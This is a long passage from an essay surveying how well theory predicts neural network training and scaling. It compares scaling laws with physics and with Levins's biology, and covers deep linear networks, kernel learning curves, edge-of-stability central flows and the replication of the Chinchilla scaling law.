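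The hydrogen atom is a less suitable comparison because it is a real atom, and the standard solution gives the wavelengths of its light to about one part in 100,000. Nobody has a comparable solution for a network that people use in practice.

**Empirical laws.** Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside many physical laws, including those of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and Hubble. These laws vary widely in precision. In 1929, Edwin Hubble found that distant galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distances. The form of his law was right, but his constant was about seven times too large, so astronomers knew that the universe is expanding long before they knew how fast.

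Kepler's third law sets a higher standard. It says that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the law predicts a year of about 11.9 Earth years, which matches observation. The constant of proportionality is the same for every planet. A scaling law also has a simple form, but its constants have to be fitted again for each new setting.

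**Universal behaviour.** The last and weakest comparison is with critical phenomena. As a liquid and its vapour are heated towards the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature gap, with an exponent of about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent, although magnets and liquids otherwise have little in common. Physicists have calculated the exponent and can explain which details affect it.

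The claim that large models learn similar representations is much less developed. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity, so they have nothing like the shared exponent to explain. The similarity may turn out to be the same sort of phenomenon, but for now that is mostly a hope.

### Steam engines and the value of a limit

Simon and colleagues also find encouragement in the history of technology. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a science of heat, and the effort to understand the engines led to thermodynamics, which explained much more than engines. Inventors likewise developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error, and the resulting theory of aerodynamics improved later designs and helped explain how birds fly.

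Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of the limits of such engines in 1824. Theory can follow technology by more than a century, so the lack of a theory of deep learning today is not strong evidence that there will never be one. But thermodynamics and aerodynamics are selective examples, because they are famous for having succeeded, so they provide little evidence of how often theory follows technology.

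What Carnot's theory provided is also relevant to the dispute about precision. It did not predict how efficient a particular engine would be. In its later form, it says that no engine can turn more than a fraction

1 − T_c/T_h

of its heat into work, where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c is the temperature at which the engine gives off waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C and waste heat at 40°C, the limit is 26%. Real engines of the time did far worse. But the formula told engineers that hotter steam would help, whatever the design of the engine. At 250°C, the limit is 40%.

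Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines is a bound, like the generalisation bounds that learning theorists prove, and it is very useful in physics. Unlike most generalisation bounds, it is tight, because an ideal engine would reach it exactly. An engineer whose engine falls short can look for the cause in friction or escaping heat. But when a network does much better than its generalisation bound, the gap may come only from a loose step in the proof.

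### The biologists who gave up precision

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, defended a kind of theory that has no place in learning mechanics. Plant and animal populations evolve, their members age, compete and move, and their environment changes. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations. Levins argued against attempting one because some of the hundreds of constants would each take a lifetime to measure, nobody could solve the equations, and the solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

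Levins wanted models that were general, realistic and precise, but thought biologists had to sacrifice one of these virtues to get the other two. Some studied one species closely and made exact short-term predictions. Others, including most physicists who moved into biology, wrote general equations that left out important facts, such as the delay between a change in food supply and a change in population size. They hoped their errors would cancel out, and planned to add realism later. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends up or down, and he used them to predict inequalities, such as which of two environments would have more specialised species.

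Each strategy has a fairly close counterpart in deep learning. A fitted scaling law is realistic and precise but applies to only one combination of architecture and data. Deep linear networks give general and precise results by leaving out something important, which theorists hope to put back later. A directional account of why networks learn simple patterns first is meant to apply to all real networks but has no numbers.

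Levins knew that a model without numbers could mislead, because its conclusions might depend on some arbitrary simplification. He therefore studied the same problem with several models that simplified it in different ways. If they all led to the same result, he called it a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he concluded that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions after reaching that result with a model of two distinct habitats, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model of the genetics.

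A claim that failed this test was that species able to multiply quickly have smaller populations on average. Levins reported that it followed from a standard equation for growth, but that it could be reversed by adding one term for animals lost to predators:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate, K is the number the environment can support, and p is the rate of loss to predators. The population is steady when x = K(1 − p/r). Suppose K is 1,000 and p is 0.1. A species with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with a rate of 0.5 settles at 800, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population.

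His work on fruit flies in Puerto Rico shows what directional claims can survive. He wanted to measure how wide a range of conditions each species used, and found two reasonable formulas. If p is the share of a species' total catch that came from one particular collection, the breadth B is given by

log B = −Σ p log p  or  1/B = Σ p²

There were 21 collections, so the breadth could be at most 21. For *Drosophila melanogaster*, the logarithmic formula gave 14.4 and the other gave 10.5. For *Drosophila repleta*, they gave 5.5 and 4.2. *Melanogaster* therefore has the broader range under both formulas, though the values differ. But a third species had values of 13.9 and 12.0, so its range is narrower than that of *melanogaster* under the logarithmic formula and broader under the other. Researchers who compare the representations of two networks face the same difficulty, because a small difference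 in similarity may show up under only some reasonable measures, while a large one may show up under all of them.

Levins wrote that biologists were in the long run interested in qualitative results, and that quantitative results mattered only for testing hypotheses. Someone in the tradition of Popper could reply that testing hypotheses is a very large part of science.

### Whether the trade-off is real

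In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued against Levins that generality, realism and precision cannot always vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. For example, adding a term for predators to an equation makes it more realistic and more general, since setting the new constant to zero gives back the original equation. If biologists can measure the constant, the equation need not be less precise. Orzack and Sober also doubted that agreement between models proves much when all the models are known to be false, because the models may share the same mistake.

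Levins replied that he had been writing about trade-offs in how people build models, and that Orzack and Sober had turned this into a classification of the models themselves. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* also defends him against their argument, attributing the trade-off to the complexity of living systems and the severe limits on what people can do. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets his article mainly as a case for using several idealised models. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* examines a related trade-off and concludes from three case studies that the best balance depends heavily on context, and that there is no strict theoretical limit.

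If the trade-off comes from human limitations, it should be milder for neural networks than for fruit flies, because two of the three obstacles Levins described, measuring the constants and solving the equations, are much smaller. The third obstacle, understanding the solution, remains. A list of several billion weights is an exact solution, but it means as little to a person as the solution to Levins's 100 equations would have. Theorists of training therefore have less excuse than biologists for leaving their theories untested, but they still have a good reason to simplify.

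The objection about shared mistakes applies to deep learning. Many solvable models, for instance, assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, but real text and images do not. If ten such models agree, they may agree because they share this assumption.

### How an unrealistic model can explain

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that an account of how a simple model explains something should say why the missing details are unimportant. They thought philosophers who assume, as many do, that such a model explains because it gets the important features right were giving an incomplete account.

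One example is a model of a fluid in which particles hop between points on a grid of hexagons and change direction by simple rules when they collide. Real molecules don't move this way, but when physicists average over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same shape as the flow of real water, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. The model explains the flow because physicists can show that a very wide range of systems would flow this way. The particles must interact only with their neighbours, collisions must conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and the grid must be symmetrical enough. An earlier model gave the wrong flow because its square grid favoured some directions over others.

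The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2015 that this account may amount to the one it was meant to replace, because the local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry are features that the model shares with real water. Even if he is right, Batterman and Rice identified a demand that theorists of training can try to meet. A result about deep linear networks would explain ordinary networks much better if someone showed that the nonlinear steps make no difference to the phenomenon in question. Without that, the resemblance between the two could be a coincidence.

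An unrealistic model can still be precise. A model that treats a fluid as a grid of particles gives the right shape for the whole flow, although it would be useless for predicting the path of any molecule. A simplified model can predict exactly only the quantities that are insensitive to the details it leaves out.

### Which science training resembles

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts argues that physics and machine learning are both possible because a small number of rules govern a very wide range of phenomena, a property he calls *sparsity*. Learning would be hopeless without something like it. For example, there are 512 possible black-and-white images with nine pixels, and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them into two categories. Averaged over all of these ways, no learning method does better than guessing. Networks succeed because the categories people care about are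 a tiny and highly structured selection of them.

This is a good reason to think a theory is possible, but it does not show what the structure is. In that respect, training differs from the most exact parts of physics. A physicist needs only the equations and a few constants to calculate the magnetism of an electron, whereas a theorist of training also needs to know something about the data, which may contain a trillion words.

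The science of materials may be a better guide than the physics of single particles. When an engineer puts a weight on the middle of a beam supported at both ends, the middle sinks by

FL³/(48EI)

where F is the force, L is the length of the beam, I depends on the shape of its cross-section, and E is the stiffness of the material. Most of this comes from theory, including the fact that a beam twice as long sinks eight times as far. But engineers do not usually derive E from the behaviour of the atoms. They stretch a sample of the steel and measure it. They can then predict how any beam of that steel will bend, because they did not adjust E to fit the beam in question.

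A theory of training could work the same way if one set of measured constants for a dataset applied to many architectures and learning rules. Steel is a favourable case, though, because its stiffness varies little from piece to piece. A text dataset might need new constants for every architecture, and measuring them would then be little better than fitting the loss curve.

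## How accurately theory predicts the course of training

Theorists can already calculate parts of the course of training, but only by simplifying the network or how it is trained. The theory of deep linear networks leaves out every nonlinear step. Kernel theory keeps the nonlinear steps but assumes that the weights hardly change. The theory of the edge of stability applies to ordinary networks whose weights change freely, but it works best for full-batch training.

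### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices that a single matrix could replace, so nobody would use one for a difficult task. Theorists study it because its weights multiply each other, so they change nonlinearly during training, as in ordinary networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves exactly for how the weights change in a special case.

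The analysis began with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. In this case, everything the network can learn is contained in the correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits these correlations into *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs and has a strength, s. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong mode might link the difference between plants and animals to having leaves or being able to move. A weaker mode might link the difference between two kinds of fish to their colours.

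Let u be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode. It should grow from nearly zero to s. The mode passes through a weight a in the first layer and b in the second, so u = ab. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so both change very slowly while both are tiny. If they start equal, the equation for the mode is

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

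where t is the number of steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The table gives the result for two modes when the learning rate is 0.001 and both start at u₀ = 0.000001.

| Step | Learned of a mode with strength 4 | Learned of a mode with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 69% | Under 0.01% |
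| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 7,000 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 9,000 | Over 99.9% | 98.5% |

The loss drops near step 2,000, stays almost level for several thousand steps, and drops again near step 7,000. A network takes about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀) to learn half of a mode of strength s, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

The network learns the modes one after another because it has a hidden layer. Without one, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and the network would have half-learned each mode after about 690 steps. Small starting weights also help keep the modes apart. If u₀ were raised to 0.01, the halfway points would be about 1,550 steps apart instead of 5,000, and the two drops in the loss would start to merge. Simon and colleagues list other conditions that strengthen the tendency to learn one thing at a time, including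 more layers and noisier batches.

Several assumptions make the equation solvable. The input features must be uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts, and the learning rate must be small enough for training to follow a smooth path. The starting weights must also line up with the modes, so that each mode uses separate hidden neurons or combinations of them. The modes compete when the starting weights are random, as they ordinarily are. An experimenter would have to calculate the modes before training to choose weights that line up with them.

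Saxe and colleagues tested how much the last assumption matters. They made an artificial dataset of 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree so that closely related items shared more properties. They trained linear networks on it from small random weights, as well as networks whose neurons have an S-shaped response. For each mode, they compared when the network had learned half of it with the predicted time, repeating the simulation from 100 random starts. The networks learned later than predicted because the modes competed and, in the nonlinear networks, because of the shape of the neurons' response.

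Saxe and colleagues called their formula "a reasonable approximation" for both kinds of network, but warned that the similarity between the linear and nonlinear networks probably depended on the problem. Unlike photographs and text, the inputs in this dataset met the first assumption exactly.

The theory also predicts that if the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the trained network keeps only the strongest modes. For networks with many layers, Saxe and colleagues found a class of random starting weights for which the learning time does not keep growing with depth. With the right size, those weights also helped gradients pass through deep nonlinear networks.

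The survey *Neural networks* (2023) describes the "gold standard" as an exact solution for both training error and error on new data, at any depth and for any data. The equation for one mode falls far short of this. The survey's linear-network models of child development also agree with observation qualitatively, in that the networks, like children, learn broad distinctions before finer ones. An ordinary network can learn in the predicted order but at different times than predicted.

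Researchers have more recently tried to add the nonlinear steps back. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks of ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a neuron is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign, and the theory calculates the course of training from linear networks or modules built out of them.

### The neural tangent kernel

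Kernel theory instead approximates a network by a function that is linear in the weights but can still depend in a complicated way on the input, such as an image.

Suppose a network's output for an example x′ is too high by an amount e. One step of gradient descent on the loss ½e² changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the output for some other input x then changes by

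−ηe·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K, called the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much learning from one example changes the output for another. If K is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the error is 1, the output for x falls by 0.05.

K changes as an ordinary network's weights change, but it stays fixed in a linearised network because the gradients are constant. Training the linearised network with small steps on squared error is then equivalent to *kernel regression*, an older statistical method with an exact formula for its answer.

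Predicting the test error takes more work. A kernel has a set of *eigenfunctions*, which are patterns over the inputs, and each has an eigenvalue, λᵢ, which is larger for patterns that the regression learns more easily. In the simplest case, with n training examples, theorists first find the number κ that satisfies

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

Each term in the sum is the fraction of one pattern that the regression learns. The fractions have to add up to n, so the examples act as a budget, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues take most of it. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), by Simon, Dickens, Karkada and DeWeese, treats this as a conservation law. If the correct function contains an amount vᵢ of pattern i and the labels have no noise, the predicted test error is

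[n / (n − Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²)] · Σ (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² vᵢ²

The second factor is the error from what the regression has not learned, and the first is the amount by which overfitting multiplies it.

Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with an eigenvalue of 1 and 1,000 patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.001. With 101 examples, κ is about 0.01, and the regression learns 99% of each strong pattern but only 9% of each weak one. If the correct function consists of strong patterns and has an average squared size of 1, the test error is about 0.0001. If it consists of weak patterns instead, the error is 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero. With 510 examples, this error falls to 0.51.

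Theorists derived this formula by assuming that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, and it is exact only in an infinite limit. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, say that realistic problems never meet these conditions, but that earlier experiments found that its errors were small even with modest numbers of examples.

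### Predicting learning curves for real images

To use the formula, a theorist needs the eigenvalues and the amount of each pattern in the correct function. Theorists usually build a matrix with an entry for every pair of examples and calculate its eigenvectors numerically, which gives little insight into what makes a dataset easy or hard to learn.

Karkada and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating the images as if they came from a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by the directions in which the images vary and the variance γᵢ in each. The eigenfunctions are then approximately Hermite polynomials in those directions. Each eigenvalue is a product of variances multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, if the first two variances are 0.5 and 0.1, the square of the first direction has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.25,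 while the product of the two directions has one proportional to 0.05, so the regression needs fewer examples to learn the square.

They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. For real images it is a conjecture, which they tested on three datasets. CIFAR-5m has over five million small synthetic images that resemble photographs of animals and vehicles, SVHN has over 600,000 images of house numbers, and ImageNet-32 has photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals, even digits from odd ones, and prime digits from composite ones.

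The predicted and measured learning curves lie close together. The theory also predicts how many examples the regression needs to bring its error down to 0.5 on artificial targets, and it is accurate about the number itself as well as how quickly that number grows with difficulty. The agreement is shown in graphs rather than summarised as an average error, so readers have to judge by eye how close it is.

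These predictions are derived in the sense that Karkada and colleagues fitted nothing to the learning curves. They measured the variances from the images and the amounts of each pattern from the labels. They used a single set of label measurements for several kernels, much as engineers measure the stiffness of steel once and use it for many beams.

However, measuring how much of each pattern the labels contained took 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 polynomials. Karkada and colleagues say they can hope to predict the regression's performance only up to the number of examples they used for the measurement. The method therefore explains why a task needs a certain amount of data, but a company could not use it to predict the benefit of collecting more data than it already has.

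The agreement also depends on the data and the kernel. The *effective dimension* of the data, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. Each CIFAR-5m image contains 3,072 numbers, but the effective dimension is only about 9, which was enough for a smooth kernel. The Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak, usually needed at least 20. To reach that for SVHN, the researchers evened out the variances somewhat and scaled every image to the same size.

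The conjecture was less accurate for simpler, less Gaussian data. It worked best for images like those in CIFAR, less well for house numbers, worse for handwritten digits, and worst for a table of facts about mushrooms. This is encouraging for anyone interested in complex data, but nobody has precisely defined "Gaussian enough", so it is hard to know beforehand whether a new dataset qualifies.

Karkada and colleagues say that much of the difficulty was in finding and fixing errors in individual steps of the calculation. For instance, they replaced their first methods for measuring the labels because those methods gave poor predictions on real tasks. This is normal scientific work, but it means the published agreement partly reflects choices they made after seeing failures. A test on a new dataset, with the method and preprocessing decided in advance, would be more demanding.

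### Lazy and rich training

The kernel predictions apply to a neural network only if its kernel stays nearly constant, as it does in lazy training. In rich training, the kernel changes along with the weights and the representations.

The linear network with weights a and b shows how large the resulting error can be. Its kernel is proportional to a² + b², which equals 2u when the two weights are equal. If u grows from 0.000001 to 1, the kernel grows a millionfold. A linearised version keeps the kernel at its starting value, so it would take about 347 million steps to learn half of a mode, while the real network takes 6,900. But if a and b both start at 10 and u only has to grow from 100 to 101, the kernel changes by 1% and the linearised prediction is very accurate.

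Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazy for the same reason, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to produce the right output. This is why the weights of the 200-neuron network that Simon and colleagues describe hardly moved when the constant was 30. Whether training is lazy also depends on the network's width and on how its output scales with width.

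A lazy network can reach a low training loss, but it has to use the features it started with. Suppose the correct answer depends on only one of 1,000 directions in the input. A rich network can strengthen the weights that respond to that direction, whereas a lazy one keeps treating many irrelevant directions as equally important. This is why kernel theory tends to overestimate how much data networks need.

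Karkada and colleagues also tested whether kernel theory can predict anything useful about rich training. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 ReLU neurons, each on a single polynomial, and counted the steps until the error fell to 0.1. The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predicted, both on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m. But the times did not match the kernel prediction. Training time is proportional to 1/λ in lazy training, where λ is the eigenvalue, but they found that it was proportional to 1/√λ in rich training. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn in lazy training but only 10 times as long in rich training.

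This exponent stayed at about one half when the depth, width, learning rate, batch size or variances changed. In even richer training it was about 0.4, though Karkada and colleagues suspect that this value depends on the settings.

The exponent comes from experiments. The theory of deep linear networks gives the same exponent for the simplest polynomials, which have degree 1 and depend on one direction. The correlation between such a polynomial and the input is proportional to √λ, and the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the correlation. A linear network can't learn higher-degree polynomials, so this calculation doesn't explain why they follow the same rule.

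### Why sharpness stops near 2/η

Deep linear theory and kernel theory usually treat training as a smooth path, which is a good approximation only when the learning rate is small. At larger learning rates, the discrete steps can make training unstable. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows when λ is above 2/η.

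With a learning rate of 0.02, the curvature threshold is 100. At a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8, so after ten steps the weight is about a tenth of its original size. At a curvature of 110, each step multiplies the weight by −1.2, so after ten steps it is about six times its original size.

The usual theories of optimisation assume that the sharpness (the maximum curvature of the loss) stays below the threshold throughout training, so that the loss falls at every step. When Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent in 2021, they found that the sharpness repeatedly rose above the threshold and fell back. Existing theory could not explain why training didn't break down.

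*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* describes a typical training run of a vision transformer, a transformer adapted for images. The learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness climbed for about 2,900 steps and then passed 200. The weights began to oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness quickly fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again. Around step 3,600, the second-largest curvature also reached 200, and the weights began oscillating in two directions at once.

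Alex Damian and colleagues explained the sudden fall in 2022. Their mechanism, *self-stabilisation*, is easiest to see in a valley whose width varies along its length. Let w be the position across the valley and v the position along it, and let the loss be

L = ½S(v)w²

where S(v) is the curvature across the valley. As w bounces from one side to the other, the gradient along the valley is ½w²S′(v), where S′(v) is the rate at which the curvature rises with v. The square makes w² positive on both sides, so every bounce moves v towards the part of the valley where the curvature is lower.

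Suppose the learning rate is 0.02 and the curvature rises by 1 for each unit of v. A step lowers v by 0.01 when w is 1 and by 1 when w is 10. The effect is negligible while the oscillations are small but becomes a hundred times stronger when they are ten times wider, so the sharpness falls abruptly.

Standard analyses miss this effect because they approximate the loss with a second-order Taylor series, which treats the curvature as constant. Damian and colleagues added the third-order term, which describes how the curvature changes. They analysed the case where only one direction is unstable. With several unstable directions, the oscillations affect each other, and the motion is often chaotic.

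### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and their co-authors avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. Averaged over time, the oscillations cancel out, but their squares do not. If S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations in a single unstable direction, the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The first term lowers the loss, and the second lowers the sharpness. To find σ², they required the oscillations to be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising above 2/η:

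σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

For example, if −∇S·∇L is 0.05 and |∇S|² is 1,000, then σ² is 0.0001, so the weights typically swing about 0.01 to either side of the averaged path. These swings raise the average loss above the loss on that path by σ²/η, or 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.01. The calculation generalizes to any number of unstable directions.

The central flow calculation has no fitted constants, but it assumes that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, as observed in experiments. A plateau there therefore does not count as a successful prediction. The theory is tested by its predictions of the path, the size of the oscillations and the average loss.

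*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* reports such tests on six architectures. The researchers trained a simple convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of the image dataset CIFAR-10, and trained an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model to sort sequences. They used both squared-error and cross-entropy losses, and ran each central flow alongside real training from the same starting weights.

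The weights predicted by the central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights, much closer than those predicted by gradient flow. Matching the weights is a much harder test than matching the loss. The central flow also closely matched the smoothed loss curves, the network's outputs and the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction.

But the central flow's predictions became less accurate in several common situations. At higher learning rates, the errors built up faster, and at very high ones the real run sometimes diverged halfway through although the central flow never did. Large spikes also made the predictions worse. They were less accurate for ReLU neurons, whose response has a corner at zero, than for similar neurons with a smooth response. They were also less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation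 for this. They describe the flow as correct "to a first approximation", and say that it may still capture the trends when the numbers are wrong.

### Adaptive and stochastic training

The same method works for some *adaptive* optimisers, which choose a separate step size for each weight. One such optimiser, RMSProp, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. It also oscillates at a stability threshold, but the threshold applies to the curvature adjusted for the different step sizes. The central flow for RMSProp was somewhat less accurate than the one for gradient descent, at least in predicting the weights.

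The flow was still accurate enough to show something about how RMSProp works. The researchers ran a version in which the oscillations no longer lowered the curvature. This version moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp is therefore fast partly because it moves towards flatter regions, as well as adjusting its steps to the curvature. The experiment required the equation because nobody can switch off one effect of the oscillations in a real run. Whether flatter regions also lead to better performance on new data is a separate question.

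Language models are harder to predict because engineers train them with small random batches and with AdamW, which uses *momentum*, carrying part of each step into the next. The central flows cover neither random batches nor momentum. Earlier experiments suggest that random batches push networks towards flatter regions even more strongly than full-batch training does, but it is not clear that the weights then oscillate around any single smooth path. A theory might still predict the loss curve without predicting the weights.

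Two papers from 2026 each go further in one respect. *Edge Flow* models the oscillations that the central flow averages out, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* gives a law that covers training in which the order of the data affects the result. But a precise prediction that two loss curves will coincide can be correct even if nobody can derive the shape of either curve.

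### What the theory still has to measure

Computing the central flow takes longer than training the network, because each step requires finding the directions of highest curvature and working out how the curvature changes. The researchers therefore tested only small networks. They expect the flow to work for larger ones because experimenters have seen the edge of stability at larger scales, but checking this would have taken more computation than they had available. An engineer who wants the averaged path can estimate it with much less computation by training the network and averaging its recent weights.

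The flow is therefore useful mainly for understanding training, and the network still has to be trained. Some of the flow's consequences can be derived without simulating it. For example, a higher learning rate moves the weights faster and confines them to flatter regions.

Theorists also can't explain why the simpler gradient flow tracks gradient descent so closely before the threshold. Existing bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time, but the actual distance stays much smaller.

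The largest gap is that theory still can't explain quantitatively how sharpness rises to the threshold in realistic networks. The central flow avoids this problem by using the sharpness and its gradient as measured from the network at each step. For the vision transformer, a theorist could have predicted from the learning rate alone that the sharpness would stop near 200, but not that it would take 2,900 steps to get there.

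## How accurately theory predicts the effects of scale

A company can rarely afford to train its largest language model more than once. So its engineers experiment on small models first, and use the results to predict the large model's loss and choose its settings, such as the learning rate. They predict the loss almost entirely by fitting curves, but they have a rule derived from theory for choosing the learning rate.

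### Two scaling laws and why they disagreed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. With enough data, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N, and with a large enough model, it depended on the number of training tokens, D:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that engineers should use most of any extra computation to train larger models. For ten times the computation, it recommended about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data.

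In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that Ajroldi and colleagues later used:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommended increasing model size and data at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. It tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained on less data.

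Much of the disagreement came from how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard formula to Hoffmann's models, which puts the embedding at about 39% of the smallest model and 1% of the largest. Leaving it out makes the small models look much smaller than they are, so the same improvement in loss seems to require a greater increase in size, which lowers the fitted α. In Hoffmann's formula, the best model size grows as the computation to the power β/(α + β), so a lower α makes the best size grow faster with computation.

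According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song found in 2024 that including the embedding raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Porian and colleagues traced other parts of the disagreement to the compute used by the network's last layer and to training settings that did not suit the smallest models.

### The replication

Hoffmann's team estimated the best balance between parameters and data in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. To investigate the discrepancy, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again.

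| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The original team confirmed that the program fitting their constants had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The same mistake made their results look far too certain. They gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

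Rounding caused a further error. The main text of the original paper gives β as 0.28, but the more exact value was 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large.

The new value of B has a standard error of 62%, yet the curve fits the data well, because B and β can compensate for each other. If β rises by 0.02, B must rise by about 66% to predict the same loss at 100 billion tokens. The data therefore determine the curve much better than they determine its constants. The two sets of constants predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 3% of the total loss but about a third of the reducible loss, which is 0.16 in the corrected fit.

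Schaeffer and colleagues found another ambiguity in Hoffmann's data. The published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from the counts implied by the models' published dimensions. This discrepancy made little difference to the fit. But when they deliberately shifted every model's count by the same amount, up to about 40 million parameters in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. A theorist who hopes to derive α therefore has to specify which parameters to include in the count.

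### How far the fits extrapolate

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Ajroldi and colleagues' error of about 0.006 was for a much smaller increase in scale, and the error is probably greater for larger increases. For a very large model, nearly all the loss is E, and the standard error of E in the corrected Chinchilla fit is 0.03, about four times the spread between repeated runs of the 300-million-parameter model in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

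Most scaling laws were fitted to models trained on each piece of text only once. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, points out that computation is no longer always the scarce resource. When data are scarce, engineers train on the same data repeatedly, and these laws may no longer apply.

Forecasts are much less reliable for *downstream tasks*, the tests of knowledge or skill for comparing finished models. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results in 2025 and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different validation data, could change the trend completely.

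A smooth improvement in a model can look abrupt in a test score. Suppose a question requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each right independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, it answers 0.1% of such questions correctly. At p = 0.8, it answers 11%, and at p = 0.95, it answers 60%. Someone who had tested only the weakest models would have seen almost no progress to extrapolate. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by predicting p instead of the score, but they have to check for each task that the method works.

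### Two explanations for the exponents

Explaining why loss follows a power law is a weak test of a theory, because many different mechanisms produce power laws. The value of the exponent can distinguish between these mechanisms, so Simon and colleagues treat predicting it as the decisive test. They say no framework yet passes this test reliably across realistic settings.

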